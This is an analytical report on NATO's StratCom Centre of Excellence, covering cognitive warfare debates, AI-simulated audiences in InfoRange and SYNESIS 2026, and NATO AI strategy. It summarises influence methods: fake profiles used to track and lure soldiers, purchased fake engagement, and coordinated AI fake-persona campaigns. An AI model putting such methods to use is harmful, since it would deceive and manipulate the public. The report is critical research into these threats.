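The critics' second complaint is that the term has no agreed meaning, and ACT's own statements support this. Its 2023 definition includes protecting people's thinking, so NATO's defensive work would count as cognitive warfare. Yet the central idea from Madrid treats cognitive warfare as a threat for NATO to contest, and the 2024 announcement describes it as something adversaries do with "lies and manipulation". These statements leave it unclear whether NATO itself wages cognitive warfare or only defends against it. ACT replies that the concept is partly meant to provide a shared framework, but even the basic vocabulary is unsettled. According to a footnote in AJP-10.1, some nations call the cognitive dimension "psychological" and treat cognition as only one part of it, alongside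 emotion and behaviour.

The centre's own position is unclear. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), one of the centre's reports offers questions and possible action points for allied governments on subjects including "neuro-warfare", and recommends "offensive strategic communications" and better detection of new forms of influence. This suggests that the centre's researchers share the supporters' worry about attacks on the mind and their wish for NATO to take the initiative. However, they seem to see StratCom as a suitable means of doing so, so the report is weak evidence that they think NATO needs a separate kind of warfare.

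The most serious objection is that the concept could draw the military into civilian debate. ACT wants to protect military decision-making, which is plainly a military task, but it also wants to explore ways to strengthen public trust in NATO. That public includes voters in NATO countries, who are entitled to distrust the alliance and argue against it. If a headquarters treated their opinions as something to defend, it could easily mistake honest opposition for the result of a hostile attack.

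NATO's approach to information threats commits the alliance to freedom of expression and a plurality of opinion, and leaves coordination between the allies to a civilian body, the Committee for Public Diplomacy. It covers only deliberate and coordinated manipulation, so it excludes a citizen's sincere criticism of NATO. Allied Command Transformation's definition of cognitive warfare is not limited to deliberate and coordinated manipulation.

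## What has the centre contributed to exercises and to NATO's work on AI?

The centre has built exercises in which AI simulates the public, and teams from 13 countries trained with its simulated society in October 2026. The centre's effect on the exercises that NATO's own commands run is harder to see, and there is no public evidence that it helped write NATO's AI strategies.

### InfoRange

InfoRange is the centre's simulator of an information environment. It imitates the networks that carry information, how stories spread through them, and the opinions and behaviour of audiences. Trainees publish messages, and AI-driven audiences and outside actors respond. In response to the false story about the poisoned reservoir, for example, a team might issue a denial, see some residents share it and others mock it, and then have to decide whether to reply.

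The centre developed the platform with private companies and built it in modules so that it can add new tools as they appear. The centre intends the platform for diplomats, civilian and military public affairs officers, and staff in information and psychological operations, from the tactical to the strategic level. At the launch, Sārts said the platform could train people for "defensive, and offensive operations", so trainees can practise influencing others as well as answering hostile messages.

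NATO already had experience with simulated media. The Joint Warfare Centre, the NATO body in Norway that runs exercises for the alliance's headquarters, set up its own media simulation in August 2006 (DuBois, 2024, *Sixteen Years of Media Simulation Excellence*). It began with television news and later added news websites and a social network called Chatter that included trolls and bots. Six civilian staff, with help from outside, have supported more than 70 major exercises and other training events.

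InfoRange differs mainly in using software to generate the public's reactions. At the Joint Warfare Centre, staff work with the exercise's controllers to script opinion polls that show trainees how well their communication is working. Using software could make exercises faster and less predictable, since nobody has to write the public's answer to every announcement.

InfoRange was to have its first big test at Locked Shields 2024, a yearly exercise in which teams defend computer networks against live attacks. The cyber defence centre of excellence in Tallinn organises the exercise and expected over 4,000 participants from 40 nations. Allied Command Transformation later confirmed that InfoRange "was implemented" there, but gave no details. It is unclear how many participants used it, what they did with it, or whether they communicated better afterwards.

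### SYNESIS 2026

The centre next announced an exercise of its own, SYNESIS 2026. In this live civil-military exercise, AI agents would model how audiences behave so that teams could see the effect of their decisions. The centre invited its sponsoring and contributing nations to a remote planning conference on 30 October 2025, a year before the exercise.

The exercise took place in Riga from 12 to 14 October 2026. Teams practised responding to hybrid threats, which combine disinformation with cyberattacks, sabotage and political pressure, and tried to prevent panic and keep society functioning. Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026) calls it the first NATO strategic communications exercise. However, it was the centre's exercise and does not show that any NATO command has changed how it trains.

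Ukraine won the NATO strategic communications exercise. Its team came from the foreign ministry, the cabinet secretariat, the state communications security service, the centre for countering disinformation, and the StratCom units of the defence ministry and armed forces, according to a Foreign Ministry account relayed in 24 Канал's *Украина одержала победу на учениях НАТО по стратегическим коммуникациям* (2026). The teams had to write communication strategies, adapt them to different audiences and coordinate several institutions as the situation changed. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, watched on the second day.

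Ukraine took part but belongs to neither NATO nor the centre, so at most 12 of the centre's 16 members could have sent teams. Its participation is not surprising, because NATO Allied Command Transformation describes cooperation with Ukraine, including help with using AI, as a central focus of the centre's work.

Much less is known about what the exercise found. During the exercise, Sārts said that some teams were doing well and others still had work to do, and that the simulation showed whether a team was keeping the public's confidence or losing it to the other side. The scoring method is not public. Sārts was not free to discuss the scenarios in any detail in *Jānis Sārts*, an interview by Jakone (2026) for the Latvian magazine *Ir* after the exercise. In November, NATO StratCom COE's home page listed no report on SYNESIS among its recent publications.

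It is also uncertain whether SYNESIS ran on InfoRange. The centre's announcement mentions only an "AI-enabled simulation platform", and Jakone reports that the centre's AI Laboratory built the simulated society, which the magazine calls the first of its kind in the world. InfoRange is modular, so the centre could add such a society to it, but the two could equally be separate systems.

### Can a simulated audience validate doctrine?

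The centre wants to use InfoRange to test doctrine as well as to train people, and describes it as a "validation environment for concepts and doctrines". Exercises on the platform could show whether NATO's guidance works. That would give the centre a new way to influence doctrine, because the drafters of manuals such as AJP-10 have few other ways to test a rule before a crisis.

Sārts has a reasonable argument for using AI audiences. He said before the exercise that people who play the public bring their own assumptions and prejudices, which can be wrong and can reinforce the trainees' mistakes. The centre's specialists therefore gave AI agents the characteristics of real societies and let them change their behaviour as events developed. The source for his remarks is *НАТО испытает искусственный интеллект на учениях по гибридным войнам в Риге* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper,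 Парламентская газета. The newspaper is not friendly to NATO, but the remarks fit the centre's own description of the exercise.

An officer playing a worried parent will probably react as officers imagine parents do. AI agents do not remove this problem, because someone still has to choose their characteristics and the models that drive them have biases of their own. Suppose the agents tend to trust officials who respond within an hour. The fastest team will then do best, and the exercise will seem to confirm a doctrine that favours speed, even though the designers built in that result. In a real town whose river the army once polluted, a quick denial might make people more suspicious.

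The centre could test its simulated society by comparing it with a real one. Sārts said that after 19 drones entered Poland, a large campaign to blame Ukraine instead of Russia began within four hours. The centre could feed those events to a simulated Poland and check whether opinion moved as it did in Polish surveys. A single match would prove little, because designers can adjust a model until it fits past events. The model would also have to predict reactions to events they had not used to adjust it. It is unclear whether the centre has run such tests. Sārts said that Ukrainian colleagues rated the exercise highly. They know hybrid attacks well, but an exercise can seem realistic even if its simulation predicts opinion poorly.

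One clear advantage of AI audiences over human ones is that the same exercise can be run hundreds of times. The designers could vary how much the public trusts the government, or how quickly rumours spread, and see which advice still works. Advice that works under only one set of assumptions should not go into a manual.

Simulation is already good enough to test the parts of doctrine that concern the staff. An exercise can show whether ministries agree on a message in time, or whether it helps that the J10 director reports directly to a headquarters' leadership. These tests only need a simulated audience lifelike enough to keep participants busy. It is much harder to test whether a message would change what people think, and a simulated audience cannot be used for that until someone has checked it against real people.

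### Experiments with real soldiers and platforms

Some of the centre's earlier experiments avoided this problem by using real people and real social media. In the best known, published in 2019, its researchers tested how much an adversary could learn about soldiers during a military exercise in an allied country.

Over about four weeks, the researchers set up fake Facebook pages and closed groups that seemed to belong to the exercise, and drew soldiers in with targeted advertising. They used fake profiles to ask the soldiers about their units and send them friend requests. They also searched for the soldiers' accounts on other platforms. For about $60, they identified 150 soldiers, located several battalions, tracked troop movements and persuaded some soldiers to leave their posts against orders.

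This was a single exercise, and the centre withheld details that outsiders would need to judge how typical it was. But the result doesn't depend on a theory of how audiences behave, because the soldiers actually moved. It should worry a commander even if the average soldier would have acted differently.

A second series of experiments tested the social media companies. In 2020 the centre paid three Russian sellers €300 for fake engagement on 39 posts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. It received 1,150 comments, 9,690 likes, 3,726 shares and 323,202 views. After four weeks, more than 98 per cent of the fake engagement was still online. The centre has repeated the purchases in later years.

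The 2020 results show how cheap manipulation was and how rarely the companies removed it, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. About 96 per cent of what the centre bought was views, and a fake view is probably the least persuasive kind of engagement, although it can help a post look popular.

Neither experiment is known to have changed a NATO rule. This is unsurprising for the experiment on fake engagement, because NATO has no authority over social media companies and the findings are more useful to those companies and their regulators. The experiment with soldiers bears directly on military practice. A commander may have tightened instructions on phones and social media because of it, but armed forces seldom publish such instructions or explain where they came from.

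### NATO's AI strategies

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. The full text is not public, but NATO published a summary, which sets out six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence:

- *lawfulness*: AI must comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law;
- *responsibility and accountability*: humans remain clearly responsible for its use;
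- *explainability and traceability*: people must be able to understand and review how a system works;
- *reliability*: each system has well-defined uses, and its developers test it for safety and security throughout its life;
- *governability*: operators can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off;
- *bias mitigation*: developers and users take active steps to reduce unintended bias.

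Strategic communications plays a small part in NATO's AI strategy. The summary warns that adversaries might spread disinformation about the use of AI, and commits the allies to countering it through strategic communications. At that point NATO was largely concerned that hostile campaigns could turn the public against the technology.

In July 2024, after generative AI had changed the problem, NATO published a summary of its revised strategy at the Washington summit. The revision keeps the six principles but treats AI as a tool for producing disinformation as well as a subject of it. NATO warns that AI-enabled information operations could affect elections, divide the allies, and demoralise societies and armed forces during a conflict. It also calls for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI systems, and for better analysis of how adversaries use them.

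These concerns overlap heavily with the centre's research, but that is poor evidence of influence, because almost every government was worried about generative AI and elections by 2024 and NATO did not need the centre to alert it to them. Allied Command Transformation published its admiring profile of the centre two months after the revision and chose InfoRange as a notable achievement of the year, but did not mention the AI strategy. Its October 2025 article discusses the centre's AI work at more length, again without mentioning the strategy. These omissions suggest that the centre played no large part in the revision, though officials may have consulted it privately.

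NATO's principles raise questions about the centre's own tools. A team that loses the public's trust in SYNESIS learns little unless someone can explain why the agents stopped trusting it. Biased agents could also give officers false ideas about real groups of people. The centre is outside the chain of command, so the principles may not bind it, but they would be a sensible standard for its simulations.

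NATO has since moved on to buying AI systems. In 2025 it bought Allied Command Operations a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines and analyses military data. Like NATO's monitoring tools for IEA, it comes from a commercial supplier.

### The AI Laboratory and research on influence

The centre's AI Laboratory was still in development in October 2025, and a year later its simulated society was in use at SYNESIS. NATO StratCom COE gives the laboratory five main tasks:

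- building synthetic environments and digital twins, which are computer models of real societies or systems;
- simulating audiences and developing AI-powered training;
- protecting elections against manipulation;
- developing tools that make predictions and support decisions;
- improving "agentic capabilities", or AI that acts with some independence, in the information environment.

The last task could mean agents that detect hostile campaigns or agents that run campaigns for NATO countries, which would be far more controversial. The centre also promises "validated prototypes" with "measurable operational impact", but so far the simulated society is the laboratory's only product with a well-documented use.

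The centre's AI training is a more modest contribution. Its course "Artificial Intelligence for Communicators" offers practical instruction to people who work with both technology and influence. NATO Allied Command Transformation calls the course popular but gives no attendance figures, and it is uncertain how many graduates work in NATO's headquarters.

The centre's recent research on AI addresses longer-term changes. In early 2025 it began a project that brought together experts from universities, government and business to consider how immersive and other emerging technologies will change the information environment. The project produced the report *The NextGen Information Environment*. ACT expects the project to help identify the tools that NATO will need in the coming decades, so it could influence the alliance's planning.

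The centre and Enkrypt AI, a security company, studied how an attacker could combine AI tools into a coordinated system of many fake personas. Their joint study followed such an operation from finding targets to spreading messages across platforms. Enkrypt AI's *The Imperative for a Coordinated Defense* reports 47 influence tactics and more than 350 "organic narrative adoptions", presumably cases where users took up a planted story on their own. These figures deserve some caution because the company sells protection against such threats and its summary does not explain how the researchers counted them.

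In a Latvian podcast in December 2026, Sārts said that AI was making Russian information operations more sophisticated, but that their strategy had changed little since the 1970s, when the KGB developed ways to exploit people's fears and doubts. Social media later made those methods more powerful, he said, and AI is now doing the same. According to Daily Baltic, he added that Russia combines these methods with cyberattacks, provocations and pressure at the borders to make people more afraid.

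Jakone reports that the Centre for East European Policy Studies examined 502 public channels on five platforms and found that messages matching the Kremlin's position more than doubled in the three months before Latvia's autumn election. Ordinary users writing comments, rather than pro-Kremlin channels with signs of fake activity, spread most of these messages. AI may have helped to write what those users repeated, and good AI personas would be hard to tell from ordinary users. But if the researchers classified the accounts correctly, better detection of fake ones would have stopped only a minority of the messages.
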